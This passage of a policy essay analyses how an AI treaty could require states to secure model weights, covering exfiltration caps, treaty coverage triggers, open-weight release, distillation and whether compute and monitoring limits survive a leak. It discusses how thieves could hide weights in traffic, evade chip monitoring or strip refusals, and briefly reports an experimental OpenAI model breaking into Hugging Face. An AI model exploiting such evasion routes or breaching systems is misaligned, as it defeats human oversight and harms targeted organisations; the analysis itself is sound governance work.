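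This is the most demanding weight security duty in any of these proposals, at least as an aim. The supplement doesn't assign it one of RAND's security levels, but a deal between the United States and China would require SL5, because each side's weights would be a top-priority target for the other's intelligence service. SL5 is far more demanding than the protection from rogue actors in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

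The preferred version, "total research transparency", divides the information in research data centres into three databases:

- An opaque database holds the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers a model calculates while it works), some of the training data and some of the training settings. No human can look at its contents directly.
- An internal database holds everything else, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning.
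- A public database records all the information that enters or leaves the research data centre.

Under Plan A, anyone could request material from the internal database, and members of the public could buy computing time to run their own experiments on unfinished models. They would have the same access as the company's researchers, who also couldn't see the weights. Some of RAND's experts would have given a few dozen people access to the weights, but under Plan A even those people would have no direct access.

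A cap on outgoing data would also protect the weights, because everything that leaves a research data centre would share a connection of about 1 megabyte per second. Copying a 1-terabyte model at that speed would take 11.6 days, so the cap alone would not stop a thief who controlled the whole connection. But users would have to bid for the bandwidth at auction, and a copy of everything they sent would go into the public database, so a thief would have to disguise the weights to escape notice. If the thief could hide them in 1% of the traffic, copying them would take a little over three years.

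In the current race, a three-year-old model would be worth little, but it would be worth more under Plan A, which deliberately slows progress. The public database could help a thief, because an insider could hide the weights in ordinary research data for an accomplice anywhere in the world to download. The cap gives people time to notice the theft, and its value depends on how well they search the outgoing data for hidden weights.

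The plan also needs a much faster connection for moving weights. Research data centres produce new models, but most customers use them through separate inference data centres, which run only approved models, so the weights have to travel from one to the other. Inference centres accept any request and release only verified model outputs. This is a sound principle, but each centre that receives a copy of the weights is another place they could be stolen from. A treaty based on Plan A would need rules for that transfer and for every inference centre, and these would matter as much as the cap at the research site.

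The supplement considers two stricter ways to continue research. Under "filtered transparency", researchers would work inside a security boundary that only approved reports, the weights bound for inference centres and the researchers themselves could leave. Under "algorithmic security", researchers and auditors would have to stay inside and could not send information out. The supplement's very rough guesses are that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. Its writers say they are not security experts and would welcome better estimates.

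They still prefer the version that leaks the most, because they worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects. Outsiders who can examine the research can find mistakes in a company's argument that its model is safe, and a company has less reason to race for a new method that its competitors will see immediately. The paper's main answer to leaked algorithms is to slow the development of new ones.

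Openness about methods makes the secrecy of weights more important. A covert project today needs chips, methods and either the computation to train a model or a stolen copy of one. Plan A would give it most of the methods. Monitoring would make it difficult to gather enough chips for a large training run, so stealing the weights would become the obvious shortcut. MIRI's draft takes the opposite approach. It would restrict methods but does not explicitly protect weights, which would make training a model covertly harder than under Plan A and stealing one easier.

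### Objections to Plan A

Some critics think publishing algorithms is too dangerous, however well developers guard their weights. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that researchers who can share ideas freely will probably discover a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted governments to restrict advanced AI research to people with security clearances, as they do with nuclear weapons research. One of the plan's authors replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but was open to stricter rules if the political will existed and someone could reduce the drawbacks.

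Another participant pointed out a problem with the clearance idea. If American and Chinese officials were present in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any very efficient method, and either could then use it in secret. Secrecy from the public would not prevent that, but it would keep the method from everyone else, which matters if the main fear is a terrorist group or a small state. The commenter mostly wanted restrictions to delay superintelligence, and restrictions could do that even if both governments knew everything.

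The politics of sharing algorithms may be a bigger obstacle than the security. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract China to the deal, but that these are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* itself predicts opposition from the leading companies and large parts of the US executive branch.

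A researcher at METR, which evaluates frontier models, supports the plan but makes much the same concession. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, the researcher writes that governments would have to force powerful companies to wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The researcher expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. Such a compromise might keep the weight security duty but drop much of the openness, since companies already want to protect their weights.

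Friedman also disputes the claim that the two countries could verify the deal without trust. They would still have to trust each other's chip declarations, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors, and trust that the other side would not use inspections to spy. He notes that Plan A aims to account for about 99% of the world's AI computing power, although many of the necessary systems do not yet exist, by the project's own assessment. His objection is strong where weights are concerned, because the plan would put Chinese auditors at the sites that hold America's best models, and American auditors at China's. A hidden camera or compromised monitoring device at those sites could do more damage than an undeclared cluster elsewhere.

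*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the Plan A scenario, focuses on how the parties would handle disagreements. Plan A details how each country could destroy the other's AI chips if it accepted losing its own, but short of that, it has no procedure for deciding which research to ban. In one episode, an American president and Xi Jinping shout, bargain and threaten until they agree. The critic doubts that either government would accept such exposure without knowing how they would settle disputes. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, but still considered the arrangement a significant improvement over no deal.

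The reply is reasonable for disputes about research, where both sides can examine the same evidence, but it works less well for theft. Suppose the United States suspects China of stealing a model, and China denies it. The critic observes that radar can detect a missile launch, while the signs of dangerous AI are much less clear. The theft of a file is even harder to detect. Destroying billions of dollars' worth of chips on both sides would be far out of proportion to a suspicion, so the threat is not very credible. A smaller penalty, with a way to establish the facts, would deter theft better.

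The same critique objects to the plan's ban on new advanced open-weight models, which anyone could otherwise download and run. Under Plan A, nearly all AI use would go through computers that governments can monitor. The critic fears mass surveillance, because privacy rules would cover only a small share of that use and a government could abandon them without leaving the deal. The author who replied thought surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, and wrote that Plan A would still work without the open-weight ban and with much more private use of AI.

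Giving up the ban on publishing the strongest models would be a surprising concession from someone who wants weights to be safe from nation-states. In the comments on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a participant warned that without the ban, terrorists would engineer pandemics. A member of the team agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but suggested that better defences might prevent the worst outcomes for long enough. The exchange leaves unclear what the weight security duty is for. If companies may publish their strongest models, guarding the weights only delays access until release. If the ban stays, it and the duty support each other, but the ban becomes much harder to give up.

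### The duties side by side

The table compares the treatment of weights in four of these proposals. For Plan A, it covers the preferred version in the transparency plan.

| Proposal | Models covered | Security duty | Who checks | Consequence of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | New training banned above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³; monitoring from 10²² | No general duty to secure weights; unspecified security standards at monitored facilities | The treaty's technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | No provision; penalties are for breaches of the treaty's limits |
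| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Models above a threshold that safety institutes would set | Information security audits; no security level | Possibly accredited private firms, under public oversight | No provision; states must pause development if the institutes find the risk unacceptable |
| Country certification (Trager and colleagues) | Civilian models above 10²⁴ FLOP | Information security requirements | An International AI Organisation certifies countries | Restricted trade in AI products, if the country loses its certificate |
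| Plan A (*AI 2040 transparency plan*) | Frontier models in research and inference data centres; no compute threshold | Security against nation-states; no direct human access to weights; outgoing data capped at about 1 megabyte per second in research centres | American and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices; the public, through open records | No provision |

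## Which models and which kinds of leak a duty would cover

A treaty that requires states to guard weights has to define which models it covers and which losses count as a breach. A rule that only prohibited stealing weights from the largest developers would fail to address much of the danger, because another developer can lawfully publish a model that is nearly as good, and a rival can train its own model on a better model's answers without copying the weights.

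### Compute, tests or a list

A treaty could cover a model based on the computation used to train it, its capabilities in tests, or its inclusion on a list. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026, is a hard case for all three criteria.

According to Z.ai's own model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting security flaws. A compute trigger that counted only the original training run would treat the two models the same. Counting post-training compute too would help, but post-training uses so little that a dangerous model could still stay under the threshold. A compute trigger can also cover harmless models. A company that used 10²⁶ FLOP to train a weather model would have to guard its weights like those of a model that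 can break into networks.

Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but developers can't run them until they have a model to test. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3's cyber ability grew faster than the company expected during post-training, so under a capability trigger it might have held dangerous weights before it had any duty to guard them. Different testers can also reach different conclusions. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a think tank report on open-weight models, contrasts two releases from 2025. Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially a high risk for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek released, with few restrictions, an update of R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been safer, but the companies had no common test to establish which model was more dangerous. A capability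 trigger could also cover useful tools. For example, a threshold for finding software flaws might cover Antares, a family of open-weight models that Cisco released to help defenders find such flaws.

A list of named models is the easiest trigger to apply, but it goes out of date the fastest. The American export-control order of June 2026 named two Anthropic models. The Commerce Department had withdrawn it by 6 July, according to the Shenzhen commerce centre's *Trade Measures and Legal Services Weekly* (2026). A list from June could not have included GLM-5.3, which came out two months later.

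China's commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 16 October 2026. According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), the draft would restrict a model if it took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks in the world's top ten on public tests. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, about a sixth of the size limit. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per weight for each token of training text), a model that size would need about 52 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the draft might cover GLM-5.3 only through its ranking. But a model drops out of the top ten when enough others overtake it, even though it is still as dangerous as before.

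A better design would use compute to decide when protection starts and tests to decide how strong it must be. The duty would then begin before anyone knew what the model could do, and a model that tests showed to be harmless, such as a weather model, could leave the scheme. The duty should also end once anyone can lawfully download an equally capable model, because a thief would gain almost nothing by stealing the guarded one. But this rule would let any party end the duty for everyone else by allowing its companies to publish such a model.

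### How far open models trail

At the end of 2026, models with published weights are roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The table gives estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, the UK's AI Security Institute, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models.

| Tester | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
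| Epoch AI | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AI Security Institute | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |

The CAISI figures are the gaps between GLM-5.2's release in June 2026 and the releases of the American models it matched. The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably more reliable.

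If open release continues at this pace, a weight security duty would protect a lead over open models of well under a year. That lead can still matter a great deal, given how fast the best models' hacking abilities have improved. But if a treaty slowed the leading developers without restricting open release, open models would soon match the ones it protected.

### Unrestricted release

Many companies, researchers and governments want developers to remain free to publish. Their best recent example comes from Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. An experimental OpenAI model broke into the platform in summer 2026. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions blocked some of the work, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Ion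 Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers would probably not stop malicious actors elsewhere from getting similar abilities.

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, raised the argument at the UN Security Council in September. He said the bigger risk was that a few companies and countries would control AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). His business depends on open models, just as OpenAI and Anthropic profit from closed ones, so both sides have a financial interest in this debate.

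Governments without a frontier developer mainly worry about losing access to models. At the same meeting, Pakistan warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that losing Chinese open models would hurt start-ups and research institutions abroad even more than the Chinese AI industry. The American order of June 2026 supports these governments' case, because foreign customers lost access to two models and had no say in the decision. A country that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the American or Chinese government decides.

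The case against unrestricted release is that published weights are as hard to recall or control as stolen ones. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos, a critic of unrestricted release, who points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face's experience shows that defenders need capable models that refuse less often, but developers could meet much of that need by giving vetted defenders special access.

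### A ban above a threshold

Only a ban on publishing models above a set capability level would make a weight security duty last. CFG proposes something close to this, under which developers could publish more capable models as they demonstrate that release is safe. It wants government AI safety institutes to develop the risk thresholds and test methods, which would reduce inconsistency between companies.

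A threshold below the best model already available for download would not be useful, so a ban agreed today would have to start at about the level of GLM-5.3, whose cyber ability is already worrying. The ban would also need the support of every country with a developer near that level, because any country that stayed outside could supply models to everyone else. Countries that rely on open models would want something in return, such as guaranteed access to closed models on servers that no single government could switch off. Even the United States is some way from such a rule, since the White House's voluntary review of new models does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web.

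### Delayed release

Z.ai has already tried the compromise of delaying a release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, vetted security partners evaluated the model during that time, and Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them.

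Two weeks is long enough to fix some urgent flaws, but not to update the world's computers. A treaty could instead let developers publish a model one year after defenders got access to a closed model of equal cyber ability. Open models trail closed ones in cyber ability by six to seven months, so the rule would delay their release by another five or six months. Dependent countries would still get the model, but later, and the developer would have to guard the weights until then.

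Delaying a model's publication works best where defenders can use the time to remove the danger. In cybersecurity they can fix old flaws, although Epoch AI's Firefox result suggests that attackers could keep using a published model to turn new fixes into attacks. In biology there may be no equivalent of a software patch, and people could be just as vulnerable to an engineered pathogen after a year's wait. A treaty could reasonably require developers to delay publishing models with cyber ability and ban them from publishing models that give serious help with biological weapons.

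### China's position

China officially supports open release, subject to state control. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source and sharing. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. That month, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss export limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology.

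The October draft would let the government stop a release. It exempts technology that is already public, but Token Runner found that new open-source releases are only candidates for automatic licensing. Companies had to register listed exports as soon as the draft came out, and a week later the developer MiniMax reported that it had registered the open release of some models. According to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), the ministry's stated aims include preventing loss of control and improper proliferation.

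The draft regulates the publication of weights more strictly than the American AI Diffusion Rule, which exempted published weights. If China adopts the draft, it will have a licensing system that it could use to enforce a treaty's limits on open release. For now, automatic licensing suggests that China intends to approve most releases.

### Distillation

China's draft does not stop people abroad from querying models through apps and programming interfaces, and a rival needs only this access for distillation. The rival sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model gains some of the stronger model's abilities, even though the original weights never leave the developer's servers.

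On 8 September 2026, three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. MeriTalk, which covers US government technology, lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agencies also alleged that the companies had used multiple routes to gain unauthorised access, in breach of the developers' terms of use, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

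China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The US agencies partly agree about the technique, since their advisory recognises distillation as legitimate and useful in research (Intelligence Community News, *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*). The dispute is therefore mostly about how the companies got access, and about whether breaking an American company's terms of use is a matter for governments.

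The advisory also makes the stronger claim, quoted by CyberScoop, that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. The volume of data doesn't settle this. Billions of tokens are a tiny part of a training set of trillions, but a small amount of good data can improve a model a lot in post-training.

A rule against stealing weights would not cover training a model on another model's answers, because nobody copies the weights. Physical defences would not help much either, because the answers take up little space and leave through the same connection as those for ordinary customers. A billion tokens of English text fill about 4 gigabytes, so even ten billion would take up only a twenty-fifth of the space of a 1-terabyte model. Developers can check customers' identities and look for suspicious patterns of questions, but these measures have little to do with securing the file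 that holds the weights.

A treaty could deal with distillation in a separate article that bans large-scale access through disguised accounts, whatever the customer does with the answers. That would avoid calling a normal research technique theft. Including distillation in the weight security duty would be a mistake, because China rejects the accusation, and the two governments might then fail to agree even on a ban on stealing files.

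### Modified versions, intermediate copies and methods

Modified versions of a protected model should have the same protection as the original unless tests show they are harmless. Post-training can make a model much more dangerous, as GLM-5.3 shows. Without this rule, a developer could also make a trivial change to a protected model and claim the result was a new, unprotected one. The rule should cover compressed copies, which store each weight less precisely and are easier to steal because the files are smaller.

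Developers also save intermediate copies, called checkpoints, throughout a training run. An early checkpoint is of little use, but one from the last few days may be almost as capable as the finished model. It may also be easier to misuse, since developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests near the end. The duty should therefore apply to every checkpoint from the moment the run passes the compute trigger. Developers could keep the cost down by deleting copies they no longer need.

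Training methods are harder to include because researchers carry them in their heads, and Plan A and MIRI's draft treaty differ on whether to keep them secret. China's draft restricts some know-how, such as the technology for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, but exempts anything already in published papers. A weight security duty could be narrower still and cover only the code and written training recipes for protected models, which a developer can secure along with the weights.

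## Whether compute and capability limits survive a leak

Even a treaty that protects the right models may fail to keep one of them secret. If a thief gets a copy, the treaty's other limits may stop working too. The argument that they would has three steps:

1. Compute limits stop people from making powerful models, which takes thousands of chips and is hard to hide.
2. A thief gets a finished model without making one, and needs only a few chips to run it.
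3. The limits therefore bind only those who cannot steal.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the most detailed support for the first two steps. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, but that a cluster of a few chips can run it. If a dangerous model leaked, governments would have to find and monitor every small cluster that could run it, which might be effectively impossible.

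Deleting the model would not assure rivals that every copy was gone. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves checkpoints. Even with tamper-proof logs, someone could extract the weights by measuring the hardware's physical signals, and the developer could do so more easily than an outsider. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including the development of a catastrophically dangerous model and its release.

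The third step is overstated. A stolen model gives the thief that model's abilities, but a thief who wants a better model still has to train one. How much a leak matters therefore depends on what each limit is meant to prevent and how many chips the thief has.

### Sixteen chips and a stolen model

MIRI's draft treaty lets anyone hold up to 16 H100 chips without monitoring. An H100 has a peak speed of about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues assume that a 16-chip cluster uses 8-bit arithmetic and achieves 50% of its peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. The cluster would then perform 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5, or about 1.58 × 10¹⁶, operations per second.

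| Task | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the draft's reporting threshold | 10²² | 7.3 days |
| Reach its limit on post-training | 10²³ | 73 days |
| Reach its limit on training | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| Train a model at the EU's threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 20 years |

A thief could skip the 20 years by stealing a finished model. The 16 chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion weights at one byte each, with 280 gigabytes left for the text the model is processing.

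The cluster could also generate a fair amount of text. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so a trillion-weight model that uses all its weights needs 2 × 10¹² operations per token. At the speed above, the cluster could process at most 7,900 tokens per second, enough for about 158 copies of the model each writing 50 tokens per second. The real number would probably be lower, because chips that generate text usually spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

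Retraining the stolen model is harder than the 73-day figure implies, because that figure covers only arithmetic, not memory. Standard training methods store several extra numbers for each weight and commonly need about 16 bytes per weight in total. A trillion weights would therefore need about 16 terabytes, more than 12 times the cluster's memory. The thief would probably freeze the original weights and train a small add-on instead. This works well for removing refusals or teaching the model a speciality, so the memory limit gives little protection against misuse. The limit may do more to stop a thief from making the model much more capable in general.

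### What happens to a training cap

A training cap would still apply to any model trained after a leak. Someone with 16 chips who stole a model above the cap, trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, would need 20 years to train another of that size and longer to train a larger one.

A thief could try to evade compute limits by linking many small clusters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines a well-funded developer who does this for up to two years, with clusters of no more than 16 H100s connected over consumer internet at 100 megabits per second. If linking the clusters didn't slow training, ten of them would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in two years. But sending one full copy of a trillion-weight model over such a connection takes 22 hours, so the clusters could rarely exchange complete updates. MIRI's draft treats chips that work on the same job as one cluster, wherever they are,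 so the scheme would be illegal, but the rule could be enforced only if someone found it. This weakness in compute limits exists with or without a leak, and a thief would have little reason to exploit it unless they wanted a better model than the one they stole.

A stolen model could undermine the cap more by helping to invent better training methods. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a run that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take only 10²⁴ in about seven months to two years. Sixteen chips could then complete the run in another two years.

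MIRI's proposed ban on this research depends partly on keeping track of the people who could do it. They are so few that a secret programme might struggle to recruit them unnoticed. A stolen model that could do the research itself would remove that obstacle. The thief would still need chips for experiments, and a group with only 16 chips would learn slowly. The danger is much greater if the thief is a government that has a large hidden cluster or can disguise experiments as permitted work.

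### Why chip monitoring may miss a stolen model

Stealing weights doesn't move any chips, so governments would still know where the large clusters are, but they might not know which models are running on those clusters.

MIRI's draft allows people to keep using existing models, so its inspectors mainly have to distinguish running a model from training one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a promising way to do this with slow connections. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links inside the group but a very slow link to the outside, enough to send text but not the updates that large training runs exchange. A group of 128 H100s would have more than 10 terabytes of memory and could easily run a stolen model. Equipment that checks only for training would not distinguish this from permitted use.

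A state that signed the treaty could run a rival's model in a declared data centre without breaking the limit on training. To detect this, inspectors would have to recognise prohibited work or confirm that the chips run only approved models. Scher and colleagues accept that it is much easier to check whether someone is making a new AI than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous.

Chips with built-in controls could help limit the use of leaked weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that governments should worry less about where weights circulate and more about the chips that run and modify them. Its proposals include attestation, in which a chip signs a cryptographic report of what it is running, and a cap on computation for jobs without such reports. The paper is about published models, but governments have the same problem with stolen ones, and chips are the best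 remaining point of control after a leak. However, Scher and colleagues think that on-chip controls strong enough for use between wary states need another two to five years of development, and a thief could use older chips that lack them.

### Capability limits and limits on running models

A capability limit is mostly useful before a leak. If every developer had always obeyed a ban on models that can help make biological weapons, there would be no such model to steal. The ban fails if such a model already exists, perhaps because a company made it before the treaty or because the treaty exempts a joint laboratory. Using a stolen copy would still be illegal, but testers would have to find the copy before they could examine it. MIRI's draft provides for tests of models that come from declared training, but a thief would have no reason to declare any training.

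A thief could also steal a permitted model and train it past the limit. GLM-5.3's gains from post-training show that this is realistic. Barnett accounts for this risk by counting a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to become so. For a capability limit to survive a leak, testers would have to judge a model by what a thief could turn it into. For example, they could retrain it with 10²³ FLOP, the amount the 16-chip cluster can perform in 73 days, before declaring it safe.

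Developers might one day make stolen weights less useful by building models that run only on particular hardware or that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates both ideas as low in technological readiness, meaning that neither has even a working prototype. It rates weight security as medium, meaning that it still needs significant effort. For most of the plans it assesses, the paper describes limiting access to models, through security and restrictions on open release, as essential because the spread of models could make control impossible.

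A leak does the most harm to limits on running models. Such a limit might forbid anyone to use a legal model for AI research. The rule can work while every copy is on monitored servers. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights in a data centre with strong security and monitoring it closely. A leak defeats this plan because the leaked copy can run elsewhere.

Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but these are much harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to locate. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They mention that the limit for unmonitored clusters might have to fall from 16 H100s to 8. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, too little for the trillion-weight model at one byte per weight. At half a byte per weight, the model takes up 500 gigabytes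 and fits, with some loss of quality. Halving the limit would therefore make the search harder without reliably stopping the thief.

### If the cap comes early

One reply to the argument is that a cap set early enough leaves fewer dangerous models to steal. MIRI wants an early halt for much the same reason.

The reply is sound if a cap is agreed before a dangerous model exists, but that deadline differs by danger. For automated AI research, there may still be time. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is confident that aggressive slowing would be good once companies would rather fire all their human programmers than give up AI, and its median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030. For hacking, the deadline may have passed with GPT-6.2 Astra. A cap agreed now could prevent worse models, but a leak of Astra would still be dangerous.

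Governments may also miss the deadline without realising it. Barnett points out that nobody knows how to predict a model's capabilities before it is trained, or how to measure whether it could set off dangerous AI development by itself. He therefore recommends acting early, which is reasonable if the main risk of waiting is ending up with a model that nobody can verifiably delete.

### If the thief has few chips

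Another reply is that a thief with few chips can run only a few copies of the model. The 16-chip cluster supports at most 158, while a developer can switch its training chips to running the finished model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites an estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that those chips could run millions of copies. MIRI similarly argues that countries outside its proposed treaty could not run existing high-end models at a competitive cost without large numbers of chips.

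The gap grows if models need more computation to do their best work. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer, which is called inference scaling. Ord argues that this reduces the value of stolen weights, because the thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for the computation used in reasoning. If each task took 100 times as much computation, the small cluster could do the work of only one or two of the original 158 copies.

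A thief's lack of chips is good protection if the thief wants to sell AI services or automate AI research on a large scale. It is much weaker protection against someone who wants to break into a hospital's network. At the pace of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the UK's test network, ten copies of a stolen model could make about 15 such attempts a day. A terrorist group might need only one good answer about a pathogen. The protection also fails against a major power, which can steal the model and has plenty of chips to run it on.

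Inference scaling creates a separate problem for compute limits. Ord's rule of thumb is that each order of magnitude increase in the computation used to run a model is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of training computation. By that measure, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual computation could perform almost like one trained with 10²⁷. He cautions that many methods stop helping long before that point, although developers are quickly improving them. The better inference scaling works, the less a thief with few chips can do. But it also makes a training cap less effective against someone with many chips.

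### If the frontier stops moving

In the current race, a stolen model loses much of its value within a year because models that anyone can download catch up with it.

Under a freeze, no better model would overtake a stolen one. A model stolen in the first year might still be among the best in the world in the tenth, so the country that is ahead would have to guard the same weights for much longer. A freeze would also preserve the gap between the leading countries, which gives the country that is behind a stronger motive to steal. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. In a race, China can close that gap with its own training. If a treaty stopped both countries at once, China would stay behind, and theft would be the quickest way to catch up.

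The stolen model would still become less useful for hacking if it were never updated, because several years of security fixes would make networks much harder to attack. Better defences would help less against biological weapons. The thief might also keep improving the model by post-training it slowly and secretly on a small cluster.

A slowdown falls somewhere in between. A stolen model stays useful for longer than in a race, but the best model available to steal in any given year is weaker.

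### Security instead of an agreement

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that a country with good enough weight security might not need a treaty. They write that if the United States kept its lead through strict chip controls and very strong protection of weights, it could, "at least in the short term", regulate frontier AI at home without worrying that someone else would build it.

The plan is attractive because it needs no deal with China and no foreign inspectors. But American companies don't yet have the security it requires. The AI Futures Project warns that if the companies race ahead, China might therefore obtain the most powerful models soon after they are built. It suggests that the United States could even gain a larger lead by slowing down while rapidly improving security.

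Even with perfect weight security, China could build its own models. The AI Futures Project says that much of China's progress comes from distillation and from methods that Americans discovered, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Better chip controls and measures against distillation might lengthen that somewhat. The project thinks the United States could get at most a year or so of extra time by slowing down alone, while an international agreement could provide years and potentially decades.

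A year could be very useful, especially if Washington spent it making companies test and secure their models. After that, it would have to speed up again, accept that China was overtaking it, or negotiate. Security can therefore replace an agreement for a short time, but it's a poor replacement for a lasting one. IFP treats the two as complementary. It recommends that the US government tighten chip controls, pilot common guidelines for protecting weights at a government facility, and keep open the option of international cooperation on automated AI research.

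Good security might also make a treaty easier to reach. A government that can steal its rival's best model has less reason to make concessions for a slowdown. If it can't steal the model, it has to compete with its own chips and methods, and may find a deal that limits both sides more appealing.

### Which limits survive

The effect of a leak depends on who has the weights. The table compares a thief who has 16 unmonitored chips with a state that has large, declared data centres.

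| Limit | Thief with 16 chips | State with declared data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap | Stands; another model of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 20 years | Stands if inspectors can detect training; weaker if the stolen model speeds up research |
| Post-training limit | Weakened; the thief can pass it unseen after 73 days | Stands if inspectors can detect training |
| Capability limit | Defeated for whatever the stolen model can do | Weakened; inspectors must check which models the chips run |
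| Chip monitoring | Stands for large clusters but misses this one | Stands, but does not by itself reveal a stolen model |
| Limit on running models | Defeated | Weakened; inspectors must check which models run and what they do |

Governments could sensibly start a training cap before their developers reach SL5, the security level needed to keep out foreign intelligence services. Waiting for SL5 until 2028 or later would give developers time to train more dangerous models that would also need guarding. A treaty that allows dangerous models and only restricts their use needs SL5 from the first day, because one successful theft would put a copy outside the treaty's control.

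## What international law already requires of states whose companies hold weights

No treaty yet requires states to guard weights. If criminals used a stolen model to attack a country, that country's government would have to base any claim on general international law, above all on the duty of due diligence. This duty requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop activity under its control from seriously harming other states. It is customary law, meaning it comes from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it, so it can bind a state that has signed no treaty. Courts developed the duty in disputes over warships, smoke, mines and rivers, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about how far it extends to weights.

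### How the duty developed

The earliest leading case concerned a private company. During the American Civil War, a shipyard near Liverpool built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy. American diplomats warned the British government about the ship, but it escaped in 1862 and captured or destroyed more than 60 Union vessels. Ten years later, arbitrators in Geneva ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold for the damage that the *Alabama* and two other Confederate ships had done. *The Geneva Award in the “Alabama” Claims (1872)* required neutral governments to exercise diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" that a failure would create for the countries at war. It also rejected Britain's plea that its own laws had given it too little power to act. By the same reasoning, a government today could not excuse a theft of weights by saying it had never passed a law on the subject.

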